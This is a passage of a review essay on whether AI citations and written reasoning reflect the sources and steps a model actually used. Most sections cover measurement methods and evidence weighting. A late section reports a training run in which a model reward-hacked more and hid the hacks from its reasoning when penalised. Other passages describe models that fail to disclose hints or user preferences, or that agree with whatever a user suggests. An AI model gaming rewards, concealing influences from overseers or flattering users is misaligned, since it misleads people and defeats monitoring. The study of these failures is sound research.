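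The three articles also earn credit as three citations, although they rest on one trial. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow redundant citations, because writers often use them to add credibility and readers may want several sources for medical advice. That makes sense if the sources are independent, but ALCE cannot check whether they are. ForceBench leaves out both the authority of a source and the combined weight of several sources.

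In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) point out that existing measures compare an answer with its sources but don't account for who published those sources. They classified the publishers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0 cited in answers about political parties. The parties' own websites, which the researchers counted as primary sources, received about 60% to 65% of citations in Japan and 25% to 45% in the United States. A party's website is a good source for the party's promises but a less reliable one for its achievements.

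Some software does look beyond the cited source. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks whether each paper in a manuscript's reference list exists, supports the claim and hasn't been retracted. The program then looks up the references in those papers and lowers a paper's reliability score if its references seem to be invented or retracted. However, it doesn't read those references, so it can't check whether they support the papers that cite them. Its score also doesn't reflect whether two papers report the same data.

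Citation scores also ignore any evidence that the answer leaves out, and they don't show whether the model used the passages it cites.

A test could reveal the repetition by reporting the number of roots next to the number of citations. The answer that cites the news articles would have three citations and one root, while the answer that cites the trials would have two citations and two roots. But someone would have to trace the articles back to the company's trial to count the roots.

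## Does a citation name the source the model used?

A post-rationalised citation supports an answer that the model produced without using the source. It can look identical to a faithful citation, so to tell them apart, researchers change the model's input and see how the output changes, or examine the model's internal calculations.

### Planting an answer in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command-R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave the model real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address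 and asked again. The model also cited the Nixon passage this time.

The researchers analysed only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the model repeated its original statement. Among documents that contained planted words, the model cited 12% of those chosen at random, 57% of those it had previously judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% of those it had previously cited for something else.

These rates are for planted text, so they don't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The original passages were also still in the input, so the model may have taken "Carl Weathers" from one of them and then added an unnecessary citation. The test is good at catching citations that a model attaches by matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

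A later version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), checks whether the planted documents might have been enough to answer the question. The model reproduced its statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the planted document, and in roughly 30% to 40% when given passages it had originally cited. Most planted documents weren't sufficient, but surprisingly, the originally cited passages usually weren't either. Either the model's wording is unstable, or some of the original citations were also unfaithful.

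### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test more directly whether an answer came from the passages. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

1. Ask a question with retrieved passages in the model's input, and find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles. Drop the case if the value also appears in the question.
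3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count the claim as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

In the migraine example, a researcher could test whether the model used the passages by changing "four migraine days" to "six" throughout them and checking whether the answer changes to match.

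In one of the real cases, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 1037 but cited two of those passages, so its citation was not faithful. In another case, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. The model repeated that year, and its citation was faithful even though the answer was false.

The researchers asked each of six small open models 800 factual questions. A claim was testable if it contained a suitable value and the model's second answer showed where that value came from.

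| Model | Testable claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources about as readily when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so users can't infer from a citation that the model got its answer from a source. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but model family also mattered, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The study didn't include large commercial models, but others could run the substitution test on them because it requires only control over the passages.

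The rates depend heavily on details of the method. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed values in the passages but not in the titles, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and be counted as having remembered it. Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

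### What a model does with a false passage

The rate also depends on the size of the edit. It was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may simply be good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence", and consider the smallest edits the closest to a test of where an answer came from.

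But even a small edit creates a conflict between the model's memory and the passage. With the original passage, the two usually agree, and either could produce the answer. The test overcounts answers from memory if the model first read the answer in the passage and turned to memory only because the edited date conflicted with it. It undercounts them if the model first answered from memory and followed the passage only once the two disagreed.

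The undercount could be large. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. A passage can therefore override the model's memory, but the model may not have been using the passage before the edit.

Some answers fit neither label. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, stated the original one and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20%. Three annotators who judged 120 of this model's answers often disagreed with how such cases were labelled. Their majority vote matched the automatic labels 83% of the time, and 18 of the 20 disagreements were over answers that had been labelled as coming from the passages but that the annotators thought came from memory.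 For a user, an answer that reports the source's value and questions it is probably better than one that gives only one of the two values without mentioning the conflict.

Value substitution can't settle what produced the original answer, but it is still a good practical test of whether the model would report a corrected figure. If the company corrects its trial report from four migraine days to six, a user needs the model to report six.

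*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the same idea to legal decisions by changing the authority that a model names. A model can name a genuine, accurately described case on which its verdict doesn't depend. It can also do the reverse, and invent a citation while its verdict follows the real law. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached a conclusion is a wider question.)

### Why checking for support doesn't help

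Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores from an entailment model reveal answers from memory, since running one takes much less compute than asking every question twice. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their main entailment model averaged 0.51 across the six language models, and three other entailment models were not reliably better than chance either.

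The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. That argument is sound for ordinary answers, because even a perfect check for support would pass such a citation.

It doesn't explain these scores, though, because the entailment model was given the edited passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its memory claims, and none of the cited passages contained the value it gave. For claims from the passages, 96.5% of citations pointed to a passage with the right value. A careful reader or a search for the number would have caught the difference, but the entailment model scored the memory claims as slightly better supported on average, 0.33 against 0.21. The experiment therefore shows that these classifiers overlook wrong dates. Better classifiers would also miss post-rationalisation, but that follows from the definition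 of post-rationalisation rather than from the experiment.

### Removing passages

Another approach is to delete part of the input and see whether the answer becomes less likely. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, usually works with sentences. It deletes a random selection of them, calculates the probability $p$ that the model would still give its original statement, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits the equation

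$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score, and $b$ is a constant. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of deletion were enough to pick out the two sentences that mattered from an input of 98.

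Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences. This lowered the probability of the original answer at least as much as deleting sentences chosen by most competing methods, such as ranking by similarity to the answer. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time.

However, deletion works poorly when two passages contain the same information. Suppose a model gives its answer about the migraine drug with 95% probability if its input includes at least one of the news articles, and with 5% probability if it includes none. If there is one article, an ideal fit of the equation gives it a weight of 5.9. With two, each gets 2.9, and with three, each gets 1.5. With thirty, every weight is practically zero, because random deletion almost never removes them all. Deleting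 one article at a time is worse, because even with only two articles, both score zero.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found this kind of splitting in long documents that repeat a fact. ContextCite gave all the copies together about as much credit as it gave a single passage when the fact appeared only once. Repetition can also distort benchmarks. One benchmark's builders hid each part of a page in turn, selected the part whose removal made the answer least likely, and filtered out ambiguous cases. This kept 78 of 115 questions whose answer appeared once, but only 11 of 30 whose answer appeared more than once.

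Shapley values divide credit among documents by averaging each document's effect over every possible order of adding them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses them, but one step of its calculation assumes that documents are independent. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

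Researchers could take all the passages that state the same fact and delete them together. This would show whether the model relied on the group, but not whether the group is one piece of evidence or several. Two articles copied from one press release and two papers from separate trials could get identical scores.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compares the documents a model cites with the effect of deleting each one. The system removes one document at a time, has the model answer again, and scores how much the answer changes. The words of the answer make up 80% of the score and the citations 20%. The system counts a cited document as used if its score is high and as a "hallucinated citation" if its score is low. It also labels uncited documents as influential or not.

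In one example, a model had ten documents and had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. According to the system's labels, the model had used only one of the two documents it cited, and seven uncited documents had also influenced the answer.

This is weak evidence of a gap between citation and influence. The average score for the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. The "hallucinated" citation therefore had a large effect by the system's own measure. It fell below the threshold only because the threshold depends on the median score for each question. Scores this high also suggest that the model reworded its answer almost completely each time, which the measure can't distinguish from a change in content. The full evaluation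 covered 7,405 questions, but Faizan and Alharthi switched off the deletion step to save computing time, so the influence results come from examples like this one.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

Passages will barely change a model's prediction if it already gives "1037" a high probability without them, but will change it a lot if it has no strong prediction. Abbas and colleagues measured this change at the point where the disputed value appears in the answer. Their method averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across the six models, compared with about 0.7 for similar comparisons over the whole sentence and 0.61 for removing one passage at a time. They also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.51.

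Nearly all the useful information came from the prediction made without passages. Once the input includes a supporting passage, the model is confident of the value regardless of where its answer came from. On five of the six models, confidence at that stage predicted the answer's source no better than chance. A monitor that uses only the model's predictions during normal use would therefore miss the difference.

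The comparison measures what a model could have answered from memory, not whether it did. Among values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, 13% of claims came from memory, compared with 3% for the rest, so prior knowledge is a useful warning sign. But the AUROC fell to 0.65 among the values the model already knew, where a user most needs to know which source it used.

In practice, a detector also has to pick out which number in an answer to check, and this step lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67. For every model, at most 45% of the claims the method flagged came from memory, so most warnings would be false alarms. That could still be acceptable where missing a case is far worse than making an unnecessary check.

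### Looking inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study the calculations that lead Llama-3.1-8B to add a citation. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two slightly different inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of Uganda in both inputs. One included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included an unrelated sentence with a similar structure. After writing "Kampala", the model could open a square bracket to start a citation or write a full stop to end the sentence. The researchers measured how likely it was to write the bracket rather than the full stop.

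Many parts of the model contributed to the choice of whether to cite. In the early layers, the model matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal values at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

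They could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers' accuracy. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The shortcut would also fit the results for Command-R+, which cited planted words far more often in documents on the right topic than in random ones, though that is a different model.

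Still, the study doesn't establish that citing and answering are separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model arrives at "Kampala", so the two may share components. They also chose the unrelated sentences at random, so few would have mentioned the country in the question, and matching names was a reliable way to recognise a relevant document. Using a sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would better test whether the model cites any document that mentions the country.

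The main experiments used one small model with one document at a time. With several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

When a model answers from memory, its source is somewhere in the training data, so no passage in the input is the right one to cite. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data for the model's own words. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

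The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index sorted in advance. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". A user can open a training document that contains those words, see the context and often follow a link to the original web page.

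A match means that the words were in the training data, which can show that an apparently original phrase has appeared before. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The document may contain the words by coincidence, or quote the claim to deny it. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the tool shows a random ten, which may not include the earliest.

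The lack of a match doesn't show much either, because a model can learn a fact in one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a method that compares overlapping fragments. The new names broke each long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained. A journalist's paraphrase of the migraine press release would cause the same problem.

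Matches may also cluster in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's moral judgements. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in the decision itself. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so the 1% doesn't show that decisions are more original. But with so few matches in the decision, word matching is little help in tracing where it came from.

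Influence functions come closer to measuring reliance. They estimate how much a training example affected a particular output by using gradients, which describe how the example would shift the model's weights. In principle, this can find a source even if the model has reworded it. But Liu and colleagues consider the calculations intractable for trillions of tokens, so they search for matching words instead.

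Even a perfect estimate of a single article's influence could miss repeated evidence. If thirty articles in the training data report that the drug halves migraine days, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer. Each article would then appear to have no influence, although the model learned the claim from them as a group. The estimate also wouldn't show that all thirty got the claim from the company's trial, especially if the trial report was never in the training data.

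Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or list "model memory" as the source. That is more honest than a post-rationalised citation, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the model used its memory, and none of these methods provides one. A system could instead report something it can test by running the model twice:

> The hospital's paper supports this answer, but the model gives the same answer without the paper.

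## Can a model report the inferences that led to its conclusion?

A dependency chain includes inferences as well as sources. A model can report its inferences as an argument, with steps from the sources to the conclusion that a reader can check. It can also report them as an account of how it actually reached the answer. The same sentences often serve as both, so readers can easily mistake a good argument for a true account.

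Suppose a user tells a model, "I think the new migraine drug halves migraine days. Am I right?" The model replies that the user is right, at least for adults over a twelve-week period, because patients in the hospital's trial had about four migraine days a month on the drug and eight on a placebo. When another user guesses that the drug cuts migraine days by a quarter, the model agrees with that too, so it seems to agree with whatever the user suggests. Its argument to the first user is still sound, because the trial did find those numbers and four is half of eight. But if the model had added "I concluded this from the hospital's trial", that would have been false.

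A patient who wants to know whether a drug works needs only the argument for the model's answer. An account of how the model reached that answer matters when the question is about the model, such as whether it would tell someone else the same thing. Changing a passage in a source and asking the model again provides part of that account. A full account would also cover the steps between the sources and the answer, and any other influences, such as the user's guess.

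### Arguments a reader can check

Before models wrote long passages of reasoning, researchers often represented a model's arguments as entailment trees, in which the lowest statements are given facts and every other statement follows from the ones directly below it. For the migraine drug, "the company tested 300 adults" and "the hospital tested 200 other adults" combine to give "the two trials tested 500 adults". That statement and the trials' results then lead to the conclusion. A reader can check each step separately.

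Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReasoningFlow* that such graphs record only logical steps, so they can't represent planning or the checking of earlier work. This makes them a poor record of how a model worked, but it isn't a flaw when the graph is meant to present an argument.

Logic puzzles allow especially strict checks. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) had models solve 21 kinds of grid puzzle and broke the models' written reasoning into single claims, such as "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9." A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. But language models helped work out which claims depended on which, so those links were less certain than the program's checks. Most questions outside puzzles also don't have rules that a program can apply.

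### Finding where an error entered

Software often produces an answer through a series of intermediate texts. To summarise a book, it may have a model summarise each part and then summarise the summaries. An unsupported statement can enter at any stage, and comparing the final summary with the book won't show where it entered.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for locating such errors. It represents the whole process as a graph in which every text is a node and arrows run from each step's input texts to its output text. It then splits the final text into single claims and traces each one backwards through the graph.

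Suppose a model summarises the company's trial report and the hospital's paper separately, then merges the two summaries into an answer stating that the drug halves migraine days in adults and children. VeriTrail first compares this claim with the two summaries. The summary of the hospital's paper contains the phrase "patients of all ages", so a language model labels the claim "fully supported". VeriTrail then moves back to the hospital's paper, which covers only adults, and the label changes to "not fully supported". Because the last "fully supported" label was based on the summary of the hospital's paper, VeriTrail reports that the error probably entered in that summary.

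At each step, the language model selects evidence by sentence number, and software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation. If a claim has support, VeriTrail traces back only the texts that supplied the evidence. Otherwise, it goes back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it missed something. The user sets how many unsupported labels in a row end the search.

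Comparing the claim with each intermediate text separately would be simpler, but one process in the study produced more than 100,000 such texts. Separate comparisons would also miss claims that several texts support only when combined, such as the total of 500 adults.

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that keep all the intermediate texts. One has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and the other has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles. People judged whether the sources supported the claims. The scores below average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

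| Method | Book summaries | News answers |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after three unsupported labels | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Retrieving the most similar passages | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| Best entailment model | 62.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the sources | 61.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, given as much as would fit | 60.7 | 62.9 |

The setting that scored best found only 71% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries and 56% of those in the news answers. Stopping after one unsupported label raised these shares to 87% and 90%, but then 56% of the warnings about books and 45% of those about news were false alarms.

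The scores also don't measure whether VeriTrail finds the right stage, because the human labels cover only the final claims. Whether it does is the more important question for a user who wants to fix the process.

VeriTrail's graph accurately records which texts the model received at each step, so it is partly an account of the process. It doesn't record what the model did with those texts, so it can't show whether a fact in a summary came from the book or from the model's memory. Metropolitansky and Larson say only that the trail shows how the output "may have been derived" from the source.

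### Measuring the effect of one step on another

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, and researchers can measure the effect by changing the text.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for single sentences. In their resampling method, the model continues its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They leave out cases where the model writes a similar sentence again. The effect of a sentence $S$ on a later sentence $F$ is

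$$\text{effect}(S \to F) = P(F \text{ appears} \mid S) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid S \text{ replaced})$$

where $F$ counts as appearing if the model writes something with nearly the same meaning.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose a model notes that the leading 6 needs only three digits in 80% of continuations after writing "Let me check the first digit", but in only 30% after writing something else. The effect of writing that sentence is then 0.5.

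This measure includes effects that pass through other sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues selectively blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They left the text unchanged but prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions changed in each sentence that followed.

Bogdan and colleagues' main analysis covers 20 solutions to 10 difficult maths problems, all by one model with 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. The resampling and attention-blocking scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things, but it is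 too weak for either method to trace individual inferences reliably.

### Do the effects match what the text says?

A careful reader can't reliably see these effects either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One of these steps had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

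The more capable language models beat a simple baseline at picking out the important steps from the text, but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for this task helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers and much less on correct solutions.

Du and colleagues also found that a small model was often likely to succeed from its first step onwards, in 61% of its solutions with its reasoning mode on and 24% with it off. They conclude that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated the chance of success by letting the model finish its reasoning each time, so it may still have needed to write out the calculation. A necessary step can seem to have no effect on these estimates if the model writes it every time.

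Lee and colleagues compared measured effects with the relations that the text expresses. They split reasoning into steps and marked 14 kinds of link between them, such as from a premise to a result or from a statement to its correction. People annotated 31 solutions by hand and agreed closely. Gemini models then annotated another 1,260 solutions, which five models had written for problems in maths, science and argumentation.

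For one of these models, QwQ-32B, Lee and colleagues used attention-blocking scores to predict the links between steps in its solutions to competition maths problems. The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones closest to it.

This could mean that the model's text misdescribes its reasoning, but the measurement may also be at fault. If a model restates a result, blocking attention to the original sentence may change little because the model can still read the restatement. Repeated news articles cause the same problem when researchers delete one passage at a time. Gemini's links were also imperfect, with an F1 score of only 0.65 against the human ones. The result is a good reason not to treat a graph of the text as a graph of causes, but it doesn't prove that written reasoning is false.

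The same study shows why a full transcript makes a poor argument. In the reasoning models, about 80% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6% fed into a correct answer, and 14% led to a wrong one. A reader checking the conclusion would waste time on most of these errors. A tidy argument would leave out the abandoned attempts, but it would not be a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

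Training can change how much a model's written steps affect its later predictions. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three versions of a small Olmo 3 model, taken from successive stages of training, as they added long numbers. Blocking attention to statements about carrying a digit changed later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first.

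When the three versions had to answer from each other's reasoning, they all did best with reasoning from the final version, whose training included rewards for verifiably correct answers. The middle version was about as sensitive to the carrying steps as the final version, but its accuracy didn't improve as much. Developers may therefore be able to train models to depend more on the reasoning they write, but this alone won't make the answers better.

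### Do models disclose what influenced them?

A common test of disclosure is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early version in which researchers reordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the order.

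*CRoS* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It starts with open-ended questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint suggesting a wrong answer. The score is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Because the hinted answer is wrong and hard to guess, a switch to it is good evidence that the hint had an effect.

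In *Lie to Me* (2026), the judges' instructions require a model's reasoning to depend on the hint, not just mention it. A model fails the test if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it and then gives the hinted answer. This rule is sensible because such reasoning would mislead a reader more than reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

Hints in these tests usually come from the user, but a model that searches for evidence also reads web pages, emails and other documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How…*, tested whether the source of an influence affects whether models disclose it. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. This information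 appeared in either the user's message or a tool call result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

Gema and colleagues examined answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. This was less common for all 15 models when the information came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It was also less common for all 15 when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

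Instructions helped only a little. Asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the disclosure gap between user messages and tool results for seven models, though for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because disclosure got worse for user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points and didn't reliably reduce it.

Some models that disclosed no influence may have had none to disclose, however, because their answers matched the user's preference by coincidence. Each question has two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers took the side the user preferred. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where a model had already taken a firm position without the information, but some of the remaining answers could still have been coincidental matches. Absolute rates also depended on which language model was the judge, although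 the main differences held with a second judge.

These results matter for dependency chains because the sources in a chain usually reach the model through tools. If a press release in the search results sways a model's answer, the model's reasoning may be less likely to mention the press release than if the user had pasted the same text into the question.

### When training penalises disclosure

Training can make this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's safety work on its new model. It describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

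*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

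The 61% figure describes the model's vocabulary and doesn't mean that 61% of open hacks disappeared. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. So most hacks were still visible in the reasoning, but someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. The comparison concerns only how often the model mentioned hacking, so the rise in hacking itself may have had other causes.

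A developer who trains a model to report dependency chains could run into the same problem. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever a chain includes a press release. The model could find the trial report and use that instead. It could also keep using the press release and leave it out of the chain, and a grader that reads only the chain couldn't tell the difference. To reward an honest account, the grader needs evidence from outside the chain, such as whether the answer changes when someone removes the press release.

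Penalties are safer when the goal is an argument. If a grader penalises an unsupported step and the model replaces it with a supported one, the argument has improved, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The model could still learn to omit contrary evidence, so the grader would have to check for that too.

One small run is limited evidence, and it shows only what happened when mentioning a shortcut was penalized. A reward for accurate disclosure would encourage the model to mention shortcuts, but Google's figures don't show how well that would work. The penalty also applied to the reasoning before the answer, whereas a reported chain would be part of the answer. Developers could score only the chain, then check the reasoning for sources that the chain omits. But the same weights produce both texts, so training a model to hide a source in one could teach it to hide the source in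 the other.

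## How much is a second report from the same origin worth?

A dependency chain can show that three articles about the migraine drug come from one press release. Someone who wants to know how likely the drug is to work still has to decide how much weight the three deserve together. Counting each in full would overstate the evidence. If they are pure copies, they should count as one, but reports that share an origin can each add something. Probability theory gives the correct weight if we know how strongly the reports depend on each other.

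### Independent reports

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and each report on it is right with probability $r = 0.65$. A report in favour then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Two reports are independent if, once we fix whether the claim is true, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other any more likely. In that case their likelihood ratios multiply, and $k$ reports in favour give

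$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^k$$

If the odds start even, one report in favour raises the probability to 65%, three independent reports raise it to 87%, and ten raise it to 99.8%. If nine of the ten are copies of the first, the probability should still be 65%.

A group of reports is worth $n$ independent reports if it changes the odds by the same factor as $n$ independent reports would, and $n$ need not be a whole number.

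### When errors are correlated

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each give a numerical estimate, with particular attention to errors that follow a normal distribution. Suppose every error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ such estimates has an error variance of

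$$\frac{v}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the $k$ dependent ones are worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

$k$ sources are worth $k$ independent ones if their correlation is zero, and one if it is perfect. At a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8. The value approaches $1/\rho$ as $k$ grows, so at this correlation no number of sources is worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low".

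Additional reports from the same origin help only up to a limit, because averaging removes only the errors that the reports don't share. If thirty statisticians analyse the hospital's migraine data separately, their individual mistakes will largely cancel out. But if the 200 patients happened to respond unusually well, all thirty analyses will overstate the drug's effect.

### Three reports from one source

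Many reports are only a yes or no, and the normal distribution only approximates these. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a small model where the correct answer can be calculated exactly. Two sources each form their own reading of a hidden state, which is either 0 or 1, and each reading is right with probability $a$. Each source then issues three reports, each of which reverses the source's reading with probability $e$, independently of the others.

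A single report is right if the source was right and the report passed its reading on correctly, or if both went wrong and the errors cancelled:

$$r = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Shao and colleagues keep $r$ at 0.65 and vary the dependence, which is the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. When the dependence is zero, the source is always right and all the error comes from the individual reports. With full dependence, every report repeats the source's reading unchanged, so the second and third are effectively copies of the first.

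Now suppose that one source's three reports all say the state is 1, and that the odds were even beforehand. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3 + (1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3 + a\,e^3}$$

At a dependence of 0.3, $a$ is 0.749 and $e$ is 0.199, so the ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, and the probability that the state is 1 is 74%. One report multiplies the odds by 1.86, and 1.86 to the power 1.702 is 2.87, so the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones. The second adds 0.527 of an independent report, and the third adds 0.176.

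| Dependence | Source is right | Report reverses the reading | Three agreeing reports are worth | Clemen and Winkler's formula | Probability that the state is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 3 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 1.875 | 74% |
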